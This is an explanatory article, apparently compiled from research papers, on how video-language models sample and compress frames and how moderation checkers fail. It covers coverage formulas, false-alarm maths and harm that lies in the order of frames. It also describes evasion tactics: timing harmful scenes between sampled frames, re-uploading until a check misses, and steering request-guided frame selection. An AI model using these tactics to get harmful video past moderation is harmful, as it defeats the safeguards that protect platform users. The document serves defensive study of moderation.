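# Defending video-language models against harmful video: filtering, frame-level monitoring and their limits

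## How a video-language model takes in a video, and where a defence can act

A video-language model takes a video and a text request and answers in text. People use these models to summarise lectures and news, answer questions about footage, and help moderate what users upload to a platform. They often read the answer instead of watching the video, so they depend on the model to mention anything dangerous or abusive in the footage. Defences against harmful video are the checks, filters and training methods that developers place around the model or build into it. The model reads only a small, compressed part of each video, which affects what these defences can catch.

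### From 3,600 frames to an answer

The number of frames that a model or checker takes from a video is its sampling budget. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-minute video at 30 frames a second, or 3,600 frames in total, from which the model takes 16 evenly spaced frames. These frames are eight seconds apart, and the model never sees what happens between them.

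Many open models fix the number of frames in advance. *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists official settings of 32 frames for LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 and 64 for LLaVA-Video, spaced evenly however long the video runs. With 32 frames, the gaps between frames shrink to just under four seconds in the two-minute video but grow to almost two minutes in an hour-long one.

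Google's Gemini models sample video at a set rate instead of taking a set number of frames. According to Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*, as of October 2026, every Gemini model reads one frame per second by default, so the two-minute video yields 120 frames. Developers can change the rate, and Google warns that the default may lose detail in fast action or quick scene changes.

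A model may also receive fewer frames per second than the user requests. *NEST* (2026), a paper on film-length video, reports that the software around two of Alibaba's open Qwen models cuts a request for one frame per second to 768 frames for the whole film, or about one frame every eight seconds. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes a similar rule for another open model. When a video exceeds the maximum frame count, the system drops its normal rate and spaces the maximum number of frames evenly over the full length.

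Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, distinguish even spacing from two other ways to choose frames. Similarity-based sampling starts with many frames and removes near-duplicates. Prompt-guided sampling keeps the candidate frames that score highest for relevance to the user's request. Google's optional "agentic" mode, available on several of its Flash models, relies on the request even more. The model moves around the timeline and loads transcript, audio or frames as the request seems to need them, which Google says uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. The safety risk is that a violent scene unrelated to the request may never load.

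The chosen frames go to the vision encoder, a neural network trained on images and captions to turn pictures into vectors. The encoder cuts each frame into a grid of patches and produces a vector, called a visual token, for each patch. A 14 × 14 grid gives 196 tokens per frame. Many systems reuse encoders built for still images, which process each frame separately. Others process neighbouring frames together and so capture some motion. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that no encoder can recover an event from a frame the sampler skipped.

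In the next step, token compression, the system merges or drops visual tokens so that the video fits into the model. The simplest method averages neighbouring patches, reducing a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, a quarter of the tokens. Other methods work across frames. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, group similar tokens from all the frames and replace each group with its average, placed at the position of the group's earliest member. All these methods rely on most of a video being redundant, and small or brief details can blur when it isn't.

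Developers can compress video data at several points, and *Training-Free Inference Acceleration for Video Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what each saves. Dropping frames before the encoder saves the most computation, but the system has to select them when it has the least information about the content. Compression after the encoder can use richer information about the frames and reduces the language model's work, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for encoding.

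A projector, usually a small network, then maps the visual tokens into the vector space that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's request as one sequence and generates its answer token by token.

Zhu and colleagues compress this chain into a formula that is handy for thinking about defences:

y = h(g(V_S), q)

Here V_S is the set of sampled frames, g is the visual pathway (encoder, projector and token compression), q is the request, h is the language model and y is the answer. The full video V does not appear in the formula. The formula also shows two ways to miss harm. In omission, V_S contains few or no harmful frames. In suppression, V_S contains harmful frames, but g loses the information that makes them harmful, so h receives much the same input as it would from a harmless video.

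### The token budget

Models skip and compress so much because a language model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once, its context. Cao and colleagues state the constraint as

N × P + L ≤ B

where N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the length of the text request and B the limit. Suppose B is 8,192, the limit they cite for GPT-4, and the request takes 50 tokens. At 196 tokens per frame, 32 frames come to 6,272 tokens and fit, while 64 frames come to 12,544 and do not. Compression to 49 tokens per frame brings the 64 frames down to 3,136. So the developer can have more frames or more detail in each frame, and has to give up some of one to get the other.

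Today's contexts are far larger, but the trade-off between the number of frames and the detail in each remains. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a context of 256,000 tokens. For most of its video tests, the Qwen team sampled two frames per second and allowed at most 2,048 frames, 640 tokens per frame and a total of 224,000 video tokens. At 640 tokens per frame, the total limit allows 350 frames, or just under three minutes of video. At 2,048 frames, it allows only about 109 tokens per frame.

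For Gemini, Google's *Media resolution* gives 70 tokens per frame by default, 280 at high resolution, and 25 tokens for each second of sound. (The video page has slightly different figures, but the totals barely change.) The two-minute video therefore costs:

| Setting | Frames | Visual tokens | Sound tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 120 | 8,400 | 3,000 | 11,400 |
| High resolution | 120 | 33,600 | 3,000 | 36,600 |

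Google says a one-million-token context holds about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. At the default resolution, all 3,600 frames of the short video would take 252,000 visual tokens, which would fit in that context. For short videos, then, the amount the model processes is limited mainly by cost and speed, so a service can in principle pay for denser checks of short clips.

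### Three kinds of harmful input

"Harmful video" can mean three rather different things, and a defence that works for one may do nothing for another.

Policy-breaking video shows something that a platform's rules forbid, such as violence, crime or pornography. The system should report or block it, and fails when it does neither. This can happen because the sampler missed a scene that nobody tried to hide, or because an uploader placed the material where the model is likely to overlook it. Zhu and colleagues call the second case an observation-level attack. A person watching such a video would see the violation at once.

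When a video is used to elicit harmful help, the danger lies in the model's answer. A user might show a video of someone making a weapon and ask for the steps, which the system should refuse to give. *From Evaluation to Defense* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) labels the video and the request separately as harmful or safe. This is useful because a harmless video can accompany a dangerous request, and a moderator can have a good reason to ask about a horrifying video, which the model should then describe.

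Doctored video has pixel changes that make the model perceive something that is not there. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) concerns changes of at most 4 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value, which a viewer would hardly notice. The original footage may be harmless. The system should answer as it would have for the unaltered video.

These categories sometimes overlap. For example, a violent video would belong to two of them if an attacker altered its pixels so that a moderation model passed it.

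### Where along the pipeline a defence can act

A defence can use only the evidence available at its point in the pipeline. The table lists the main places a defence can act and the consequences of each.

| Where it acts | Typical defence | Harmful input it targets | Limit of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sampling | A cheap screen or stream monitor on the incoming video, or a better rule for choosing frames | Policy-breaking video | It has to run on every video, so it must cost little |
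| On sampled frames | A per-frame checker, which scores frames separately and blocks the video if any score is too high | Policy-breaking video | It misses harm between samples and harm that only the order of frames reveals |
| On sampled frames | Cleaning, which smooths or rebuilds the pixels | Doctored video | It cannot bring back a frame that the sampler skipped |
| On the whole clip | A sequence-level guard, which judges several frames together, in their order | Policy-breaking video, including harm that lies in the order | It usually has to sample and compress too |
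| Inside the model | Safety training | Video that elicits harmful help | It works only on what survives sampling and compression |
| On the answer | An output filter or human review | Video that elicits harmful help | A summary that leaves out a violent scene looks harmless |

Methods for cleaning frames depend closely on assumptions about the attack, and Zhu and colleagues group them by those assumptions. Some are designed for faint noise across the whole frame, some for a conspicuous patch in one place, and others for a disturbance that stays consistent over time. All of them assume that the model otherwise receives the full input. If an uploader splices in a real violent scene, there is no noise to remove, and the scene may not be among the sampled frames. Cleaning also happens before token compression, so it cannot control what the model discards afterwards.

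Sequence-level guards are often guard models, which are trained to judge content against a safety policy. Because a guard model is separate from the model it protects, a service can give it more frames than the main model gets, or different ones. If both receive the same 32 frames, both miss anything that appears only in the rest of the video.

Safety training changes the protected model itself. Sun and colleagues, for example, add trainable "alarm tokens" to the visual and text sequences, and train the model to use them to classify the video and the request as harmful or safe. A later round of training rewards the model for making both judgements correctly as it answers. This approach suits dangerous requests, where the model has to weigh what the user wants against what the video shows.

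Checks on the model's answer are the last chance to catch harm. In its advice to developers, Google calls post-processing and human evaluation of outputs "essential". These checks make sense when the model might give harmful help, because the harm is in the text, but they are close to useless for policy-breaking video unless the reviewer also looks at the video.

Services can combine these positions. In a cascade, a check that needs little compute decides which videos go to a check that needs more. On a live stream, the defence has to act before the video is complete, and viewers may already have seen some of the harmful content. Several of the defences come from work on video generators, where the check runs on the generator's output. The check may be at the same position in the pipeline there, but the videos and the people trying to evade it can be quite different.

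### Measuring a detector

Many of these defences produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts. Suppose a checker scores nine videos between 0 and 1. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

At a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags three of the four harmful videos, so its recall (the share of harmful videos it catches) is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless videos, so its false alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false alarm rate to 40%. A recall figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

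AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The nine videos make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless video. The harmful video has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A checker with a good AUC can still be unusable, because harmful videos are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are harmful, a checker with 75% recall and a 20% false alarm rate catches 75 harmful videos and flags 1,980 harmless ones. Even with a 1% false alarm rate, it would flag 99 harmless videos, still more than the harmful ones it catches.

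When a video-language model answers in prose instead of giving a score, experimenters need a rule for turning the answer into a yes or a no, and their choice of rule can affect the results. Zhu and colleagues count a bare refusal as a detection because they assume the harmful content triggered it. For dangerous requests, the share that the model refuses is equivalent to recall, and refusing a harmless request is equivalent to a false alarm. Sun and colleagues measure these false alarms with a separate set of safe queries, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

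## Checking sampled frames one at a time

The simplest way to moderate a video is to treat it as a set of pictures. A per-frame checker scores each sampled frame with an image classifier or an image guard model and acts on the highest score. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, write the rule as

block the video if max s(f_t) > τ

where the maximum runs over the sampled frames, s(f_t) is the harm score of frame t, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. They study services that generate video from text, and their checker takes 8 frames from each 97-frame clip. It scores them with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, and blocks anything above 0.45. If the eight frames scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.07, 0.62, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, it would block the clip because of the fifth frame alone.

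Taking the maximum frame score suits harm that fills only a small part of a video. If 15 of 16 frames score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the maximum is 0.95 but the average is only 0.08. Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform, sells a per-frame checker. Its documentation, *Video safety detection*, lists the average, maximum and minimum as ways to combine the scores, with the average as the default as of May 2026. With that setting, the checker reacts to videos full of explicit material but can pass one with a few seconds of it. The checker returns no score when it can't read any frames, so the customer has to decide what happens to those videos.

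According to Cao, Guo and colleagues, providers keep per-frame checks because they are cheap and carry over unchanged from image moderation. A platform that already moderates photographs can reuse its classifier and written policy. It can score the frames in parallel and stop at the first one above the threshold, and a reviewer can look at that frame to see why the system blocked the video. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial systems, so the researchers rebuilt the checker from publicly documented tools. Nobody outside a platform knows how closely this version matches the commercial ones.

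Processing time depends on the image model. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an image guard model that reads the safety policy from its prompt, so an operator can add a category of harm without retraining. The paper reports about 300 milliseconds per image, although one of its figure captions gives a time under 100. At 300 milliseconds, 16 frames take about five seconds. All 3,600 frames of a two-minute video would take 18 minutes if the model handled them one after another.

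The quality of the image model matters at least as much. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that guard models typically treat video as a series of still images and combine the results. They used UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, to test several guards built for text and images. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful videos that a guard flags with the share of flagged videos that are harmful. Llama Guard 4 scored 8 out of 100 and GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored 76.

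### How false alarms add up

A checker that takes the maximum over many frames has many chances to be wrong. Let p be the chance that it scores a harmless frame above the threshold. If errors on different frames are independent, the chance of at least one error in a harmless video with n examined frames is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a checker wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, it will raise a false alarm on 0.8% of harmless videos when it checks 8 frames per video, about 9% when it checks 97, and about 97% when it checks 3,600. To keep false alarms at 1% while checking all 3,600 frames, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than three in every million harmless frames.

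Assuming that errors are independent across frames overestimates the false alarm rate for a video. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a checker that mistakes a beach scene for nudity in one frame will probably do so in the next fifty. The errors are therefore concentrated in a few videos instead of spread over many. Suppose a two-minute video consists of 20 shots, and the checker gets each shot either entirely right or entirely wrong. Its 3,600 frames are then equivalent to 20 independent frames, and the false alarm rate is 2%. Whatever the correlation, the rate for a video of n frames can't be lower than the per-frame rate p or higher than np. For 97 frames, it is between 0.1% and 9.7%.

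Correlation between frames also reduces the benefit of checking a harmful scene more than once. If a classifier recognises 70% of harmful frames, checking three frames per scene would catch 97% of harmful scenes if its errors were independent. When the three frames are nearly identical, checking all of them may catch hardly more than checking one.

Because the correlation is hard to model, it makes sense to calibrate the threshold on whole videos. The operator runs the checker on harmless videos, records the maximum score for each, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores to get a 5% false alarm rate. Cao, Guo and colleagues did this with 30 harmless clips. When they resampled those clips 10,000 times, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88, because with so few clips the one or two highest scores largely determine the 95th percentile.

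The choice of threshold had a large effect on what got through. The researchers gave a video generator test prompts for harmful sequences of actions and made four clips per prompt. At least one harmful clip passed the checker for 27% of the prompts at the lowest threshold and 62% at the highest. Because the clips were generated, these percentages are weak evidence about uploaded video. For both kinds of video, though, a false alarm rate measured on only a few harmless videos is imprecise. A measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 30 harmless videos and 0.7 points with 1,000.

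A threshold calibrated for 8 frames also doesn't carry over to 97. Adding frames can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the same false alarm rate. Denser sampling therefore takes more computing time, and the higher threshold lets through some harmful frames with middling scores that the checker would have caught before.

### The chance of examining the right moment

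When harm lasts for only part of a video, the checker first has to examine a frame from that part. Suppose the video has N frames (N here counts every frame, not only the sampled ones), the checker examines k of them, and a harmful run of d consecutive frames starts at a random point. Each examined frame has a chance of about d/N of falling within the run. Adding these chances together gives the limit

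coverage ≤ kd/N, approximately

This is an upper limit because the sum counts a run twice if it contains two examined frames. Spacing the frames at least d apart prevents this. Even spacing is therefore the best way to use a fixed number of frames when the harm could be anywhere.

Suppose a sampler takes 16 frames from a two-minute video at 30 frames a second, and the harmful run lasts four seconds. The samples can catch the run in at most about 16 × 120 / 3,600, or 53%, of its possible positions. The exact limit is 55%, because the run has to fit inside the video, which leaves 3,600 − 120 + 1 possible starting points. Zhu, Song and colleagues note that uniform samplers typically include the first and last frames. These two add almost no coverage, since a run contains the first frame only if it starts there and the last only if it ends there. Coverage with such a sampler is 48%.

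In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) report results that agree well with the formula. They inserted pictures into short videos that ran at 24 frames a second, and sampled one frame in 48. In two of their four test sets, the inserts typically lasted five to seven frames, so the formula gives a coverage of 10% to 15%. Sampling at even intervals caught the insert in 11.2% of the videos in each of these two sets.

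With a fixed number of frames, the formula implies that doubling a video's length halves the coverage. This is a milder decline than the exponential one Cao, Song and colleagues describe. The table shows the approximate coverage of a four-second run and the false alarm rate at one frame per second, assuming errors are independent and occur on 0.1% of frames.

| Video length | Coverage with 16 frames | Coverage with 32 frames | Coverage at 1 frame per second | False alarms at 1 frame per second |
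|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 53% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 11% | 21% | 100% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 1.8% | 3.6% | 100% | 97% |

Recall depends on the classifier as well as on coverage. If coverage is 53% and the classifier recognises 90% of harmful frames, recall is 48% when only one harmful frame is sampled. Cao, Song and colleagues simulated 10,000 random insertions for each combination of run length and frame count. With 4 or 8 sampled frames, even a run lasting a tenth of the video never contained more than one of them. One harmful frame is enough for a checker that takes the maximum score across frames, but it has little effect on an average.

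To be certain of examining at least one frame of a harmful run, the checker has to sample at an interval no longer than the run. If it examines every g-th frame, it skips g − 1 frames between samples, so a run of d frames can fall entirely between two samples only if d is at most g − 1. Any g up to d therefore guarantees a hit, as long as the stretches before the first examined frame and after the last are also shorter than d. For a four-second run at 30 frames a second, the checker can examine every 120th frame, or 30 frames for the two-minute video. Guaranteeing a hit on a half-second run takes 240 frames, and on a run of a fifth of a second, 600. Guaranteeing at least two examined frames in every run requires halving the interval. Any given sampling rate guarantees a hit only on harm that lasts at least as long as the sampling interval.

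Checking every frame removes the sampling problem but still misses harmful videos. Cao, Guo and colleagues scored all 97 frames of each of 107 harmful generated clips that had passed the 8-frame check, and caught only 35 of the clips.

### Random offsets and repeated passes

The 53% above is an average over random positions of the harmful content. An uploader who knows which frames the checker examines can place a harmful run between two of them, and if the run is shorter than the gap, the checker can miss it entirely.

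Starting from a random frame stops uploaders from reliably placing harm between the checked frames, and it doesn't require checking more of them. If the checker picks its first frame at random from the first 225 frames of the two-minute video, then examines every 225th frame after that, it still checks 16 in all. For any run of 120 harmful frames, 120 of the 225 possible starting frames lead to a hit, so coverage is 53% wherever the uploader places the run. Average coverage is no better than with a fixed starting frame, but worst-case coverage rises from 0% to 53%.

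Picking 16 frames independently at random is less efficient, with a coverage of about 42%, because some end up close together. Cao, Song and colleagues suggest sending randomly chosen frames to a general model that can read images, as an extra check before the video-language model. Such models typically do not compress tokens, so they can pick up finer detail. The researchers warn that the added computation may make this impractical.

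A second pass with a new random offset raises coverage from 53% to 78%, and a third raises it to 90%. But a single pass with 32 evenly spaced frames checks as many frames as two passes with 16, and it guarantees that at least one lands in the harmful segment, since the frames are less than four seconds apart. If the platform checks a video only once, it should use all its frames in one evenly spaced pass. New offsets are more useful when it checks the same video again later, for example after the video becomes popular.

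The uploader can also exploit the randomness by uploading the same video again. A video with a 47% chance of passing the checker on each upload has an 85% chance of passing at least once in three uploads, unless the platform detects the repeats.

Passes can also differ in their frame rate. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful teen videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, ran a model separately on frames sampled at several rates, such as one frame every 3.3 seconds. Of the rules it compared for combining the results, labelling a video harmful if any pass did gave the highest recall, up to 96.57%. This is the maximum rule applied to passes instead of frames, so false alarms add up in the same way. The study reports a false alarm rate of 4.30%, which would flag 426 harmless videos in the earlier example of 10,000 uploads.

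### Choosing frames by their content

Evenly spaced sampling doesn't depend on the video's content, so its coverage is easy to calculate, but it takes many frames from scenes that hardly change. The similarity-based and request-guided methods are meant to make better use of the same number of frames.

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, developed InfoShot, a similarity-based sampler for moderation. A small image network first turns the frames into vectors. InfoShot cuts the video where the vectors change most, making half as many shots as there are frames in the budget. From each shot, it takes one typical frame and one that stands out from its neighbours. The second frame is meant to catch brief intrusions, which a summary of the main content would leave out.

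They tested it on 8,000 videos of under 30 seconds, with inserts of four kinds modelled on flashes they had seen in TikTok moderation. Each sampler could keep one frame for every two seconds of video. The table shows the share of videos in which each sampler kept at least one frame of the insert.

| Insert | Even spacing | Clustering (VSUMM) | Shot-change detection (TransNet V2) | InfoShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
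| Colours matched to the scene | 11% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Surrounded by flicker | 10% | 9% | 17% | 87% |
| Shown during a wipe transition | 19% | 94% | 81% | 88% |
| Small picture in the frame | 11% | 9% | 10% | 65% |

The gains are large, though the two older content-based methods did no better than even spacing on small pictures. The inserts were ordinary images, so the test measures whether a sampler catches a brief insert, not whether a moderator recognises it as harmful. A model may not recognise an insert even when the sampler catches it. On the colour-matched inserts, InfoShot passed the right frame to a video-language model in 98% of videos, but the model picked the correct description of the insert from four options only 69% of the time.

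On real footage of crime and violence, InfoShot's advantage over even spacing almost disappeared. At one frame every ten seconds, even spacing hit 60.6% of the annotated events, InfoShot hit 63.8%, and shot-change detection hit only 37.6%. Many of these events last long enough for evenly spaced frames to land in them, so the case for similarity-based selection in moderation rests mainly on very short inserts. Zhao and colleagues say that TikTok uses InfoShot and that it substantially raised recall for brief harmful content, but they give no figures. They also warn that higher recall can bring more false alarms.

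The frame budget in such comparisons leaves out some of the computation, because the sampler has to process many more frames than it keeps. Running a harm classifier on all of those frames instead would make each one another chance of a false alarm, whereas a sampler that picks a harmless frame by mistake only wastes a place in the budget. I think the better argument for selecting by content is that it lets a system look at many frames with little computation while the harm classifier judges only a few.

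Which frames the sampler misses also depends on how it measures similarity. When Zhao and colleagues compared frames by colour alone, InfoShot's hit rate on inserts surrounded by flicker fell from about 87% to 27%. *AdaFrame* (2026), a system for analysing advertisements, has a related weakness. By dropping near-duplicates, it cut costs by 75% on 500 videos and used 48% as many frames, with better results than even spacing. But it sometimes lost frames that differed from earlier ones only in their text. In moderation, such a frame might show a threat or a slur over an unchanged background.

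A system can find candidate frames with less computation by using the video file's own keyframes. Compressed video stores these frames whole and most others as changes from their neighbours. *RAPID* (2026) examined 2,098 videos and found that, in the median video, 81% of the substantial visual changes had a keyframe. Using keyframes instead of evenly spaced candidates raised question-answering accuracy by 1.56 points on long videos and lowered it by 0.55 points on short ones. Whoever encodes the file controls where the keyframes go, so a moderator would be safer using those from the platform's own re-encoding.

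Better frame selection doesn't help much if the model fails to use the frames it receives. ShareGPT4Video selects 16 keyframes instead of spacing its frames evenly, yet Cao, Song and colleagues found that it denied the presence of an inserted four-second harmful clip in 98% of videos. They blame the small number of frames, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even 16 evenly spaced frames would include one from such a clip about half the time in a two-minute video. The model probably received some harmful frames and failed to report them, which is a reason to run a separate image checker on the frames.

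Request-guided selection has the best results on ordinary questions about videos. *FrameScout* (2026) reports accuracy 5.9 points higher than even spacing when 4 frames are selected, and 3.0 points higher with 60. But a method does well on these tests by finding the frames that answer a question, while a moderator has to find harm that nobody asked about.

A moderation service can write the request itself and ask for frames showing violence or weapons. The model that ranks the frames then acts as a harm detector, and anything it fails to recognise never reaches the checker. Very short harmful scenes may be lost even before the ranking. *QCA* (2026), for example, ranks frames from an initial pass at one frame per second, so a half-second scene has at most a 50% chance of being among the candidates. Ranking also adds computation. *FORTE* (2026) puts one existing method, FOCUS, at about 0.44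 frame evaluations per second of video, or 53 for a two-minute video, before the main model processes any frames.

Some of the methods that *FORTE* compares pick frames at random but favor relevant ones. This protects less well than a random offset, because a harmful frame with a very low relevance score will still almost never be selected. An uploader can also manipulate request-guided selection so that it skips the harmful frames.

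*One Ranking, Any Budget* (2026) describes Adaptive Keyframe Sampling, which divides the video into time segments and balances relevance against coverage of the whole timeline. Depending on the video, its selection ranges from the most relevant frames to nearly evenly spaced ones. For moderation, a firmer rule would be to reserve a fixed part of the frame budget for evenly spaced frames with a random offset and choose the rest by content. The operator could calculate the reserved frames' coverage in advance, and that coverage would remain even if the ranking failed.

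## Harm that lies in the order of the frames

However well a system chooses its frames, a per-frame checker can only catch harm that shows in at least one of them. Consider a clip with three frames:

- A: A man and a woman stand on a jetty.
- B: They are at the edge, and his hand is on her shoulder.
- C: She is in the water, and he is looking down at her.

The man seems to push the woman in when the frames run A, B, C, and to help her out when they run C, B, A. None of the three frames on its own gives good reason for an image classifier to flag it. Harm is order-dependent if it appears when a clip's frames run in order and disappears when they are shuffled.

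Cao, Guo and colleagues, who studied such harm in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, write h(V) for how harmful a clip V looks to someone who watches it as a whole, and θ for the level above which it counts as harmful. The harm in V is order-dependent if

h(V) > θ ≥ h(V_π)

where V_π is some reordering of the same frames. Plenty of violence on video falls outside this definition. A stabbing takes time, but one frame of the wound may be enough for an image classifier.

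### Why a clip and its shuffle get the same verdict

Suppose a per-frame checker examines every frame of the jetty clip and gives frames A, B and C harm scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.15. We can prove in four steps that it can't tell the push from the rescue.

1. The checker scores each frame without looking at the others, so a frame keeps its score when it moves to another position.
2. The shuffled clip therefore has the same scores as the original, in a different order.
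3. The maximum of a set of numbers doesn't depend on their order. Here it is 0.30 for all six possible orders.
4. The checker compares only this maximum with its threshold, so it reaches the same verdict on every order.

The checker blocks both the push and the rescue if its threshold is below 0.30, and passes both if the threshold is higher. A better image model would change the three scores, but the two clips would still have the same maximum.

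The same argument covers some checkers that score a whole video at once. Many turn each frame into a vector, pool the vectors and classify the result:

g(V) = Φ(ψ(f_1) ⊕ … ⊕ ψ(f_T))

Here ψ turns a frame into a vector, ⊕ is the pooling operation and Φ is the final classifier. If ⊕ is symmetric, meaning that frame order does not affect its result (as with a sum, average or maximum), Φ receives the same input for a clip and a shuffled copy of it. The AUC for telling them apart is therefore exactly 0.5.

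The proof holds for both uploaded and generated video because it doesn't depend on where a clip comes from. But platforms have to separate harmful videos from ordinary harmless ones, not from shuffled copies of the same videos, and harmful and harmless videos usually differ in their frames too. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version in *ORDO* that applies to whole collections of clips. If two classes contain the same sets of frames equally often and differ only in their order, a classifier that ignores order can't do better than always guessing the more common class. But if real pushes more often come with frightened faces or a crowd holding up phones, such a classifier can still learn something from those frames.

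The proof applies only to a checker that examines every frame. A checker that samples 8 of 97 frames at fixed positions may pass a clip but block a shuffled copy, because shuffling moves other frames into those positions. The results then differ by chance and carry no information about frame order.

The proof also does not cover models that receive information about position, as most video-language models do. These models label tokens with their position and process them in sequence. *Causality Matters* (2025) compares these two sources of order information. Reversing the position labels lowered the probability that models gave to the correct answer by less than 2%, while reversing the frames themselves lowered it far more. So these models can in principle distinguish a push from a rescue, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

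### How often such harm passes a checker

Cao and colleagues measured this on generated clips. Their targets were descriptions of harmful concepts from two categories of T2VSafetyBench, a safety benchmark for video generators. In the sequential-action category, the harm comes from a series of steps that each look innocent, and in the contextual category it comes from a connection between innocent elements. They compared four ways of prompting on the 123 targets (52 sequential-action and 71 contextual) for which all four produced clips.

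For each target and way of prompting, the generator LTX-Video made four 97-frame clips, each from a different random seed, a number that determines which of many possible clips a prompt yields. The researchers did not use these seeds when searching for better prompts, because reusing seeds inflates the success rate. The checker was again Q16, run on eight frames per clip. The judge, a general video-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated the harm of the whole clip from eight frames in order. A clip fell into the "moderation gap" if the judge rated its harm above 0.5 and the checker let it through.

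With the benchmark's own wording, at least one of the four clips fell into the gap for 17 of the 52 sequential-action targets (32.7%). Of all the clips for these targets, 12.5% fell into the gap. The three more elaborate prompting methods produced at least one such clip for 29% to 44% of the targets. None differed significantly from the original wording, although a real difference could easily go undetected with only 52 targets. Four other generators gave rates of 29% to 46% with one clip per target, so the problem isn't unique to LTX-Video.

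None of the 71 contextual targets reached the gap with the original wording. This is only weak evidence that the checker works, because a clip doesn't count as harmful if the generator fails to show the connection between the elements or the judge fails to recognise it.

A harmful clip can pass the eight-frame check because the check skipped the revealing frame or because no single frame reveals the harm. Across all four ways of prompting, 107 harmful clips passed the check. Scoring all their frames caught 35, but in the other 72 every frame passed. With the original wording alone, 25% of the sequential-action targets produced clips of this second kind. A stronger image model would probably catch some of them. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 24% of 29 similar clips when given one frame at a time.

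Replacing the image classifier with a video encoder may not help either. The researchers tested X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text description, on 168 real clips of ordinary actions. Shuffling the frames moved the average score from 0.2429 to 0.2430, and the AUC for telling a clip from its shuffled version was 0.499, about chance. X-CLIP has position information, so the proof does not apply to it and this result is empirical. A shuffled clip of a tennis match still matches the description "tennis", so the steady score may partly reflect the descriptions used, which weakens the evidence that the encoder misses frame order.

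The researchers tested their judge as a possible defence, using it as an order-aware detector. It separated gap clips from shuffled versions of the same clips with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for per-frame checking. But the same model had decided which clips were harmful, so clips whose order it couldn't read were left out of the test. An attacker who optimises against the detector can also weaken it.

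The researchers didn't measure the detector's false alarm rate in use. The nearest evidence is that the judge called none of 64 harmless clips harmful. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 5%, which is far too high for a platform where one upload in a hundred is harmful.

### What people saw in the same clips

All these rates relied on one model's judgement, so Cao and colleagues also showed 61 gap clips and 64 harmless control clips to 110 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw the clips in only one of five forms and rated their harm from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block. The last column gives the judge's average score for the gap clips in the same form.

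| What participants saw | Gap clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% | 0.65 |
| Eight still frames in order | 59.8% | 4.6% | 0.66 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.50 |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% | 0.40 |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% | – |

The ordered and shuffled videos contain the same frames, so the drop in blocking from 70.6% to 16.0% is good evidence that participants saw the harm in the order. They blocked even fewer reversed videos, which move smoothly, so the drop is probably not just a reaction to the jumpiness that shuffling causes. For clips in which every frame had passed the checker, participants blocked single frames 5.4% of the time, hardly more often than frames from harmless clips.

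People who saw eight stills in order blocked almost as many gap clips as people who saw the full video. So for clips of about four seconds, a sequence-level guard may not need many frames to detect this kind of harm, provided it can use the order of the frames.

The judge was worse at this than the participants. It called 54% of the shuffled gap clips harmful, while a majority of participants did so for only 11%. The two agreed much better on clips in their proper order, where majorities of participants confirmed 87% of the judge's verdicts of harm. Applying that percentage to the main result lowers it from 32.7% to 28.5%. This corrects for clips that the judge wrongly called harmful but not for harmful clips it missed, since the study didn't show participants any gap candidates that the judge had rejected.

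The question also helped participants by describing the harm to look for, including that it might emerge from the sequence. Their 5% block rate on harmless clips suggests that this didn't make them suspicious of everything, but a viewer who comes across a harmful clip without warning might react less strongly. Most of the gap clips in the study came from the automated prompt search, so 70.6% isn't an estimate for generated video in general.

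The checker's loosely calibrated threshold is a larger source of uncertainty, since the 32.7% figure could be anywhere from 27% to 62%. The gap clips were also generated from prompts for this specific kind of harm, so the percentages are only suggestive for uploaded video. Single frames of a real assault may show signs of harm that are missing from a clip generated from a prompt for innocent-looking steps. It remains an open question how much of the harmful video on a platform is harmful only because of the order of its frames.

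### How well video-language models read order

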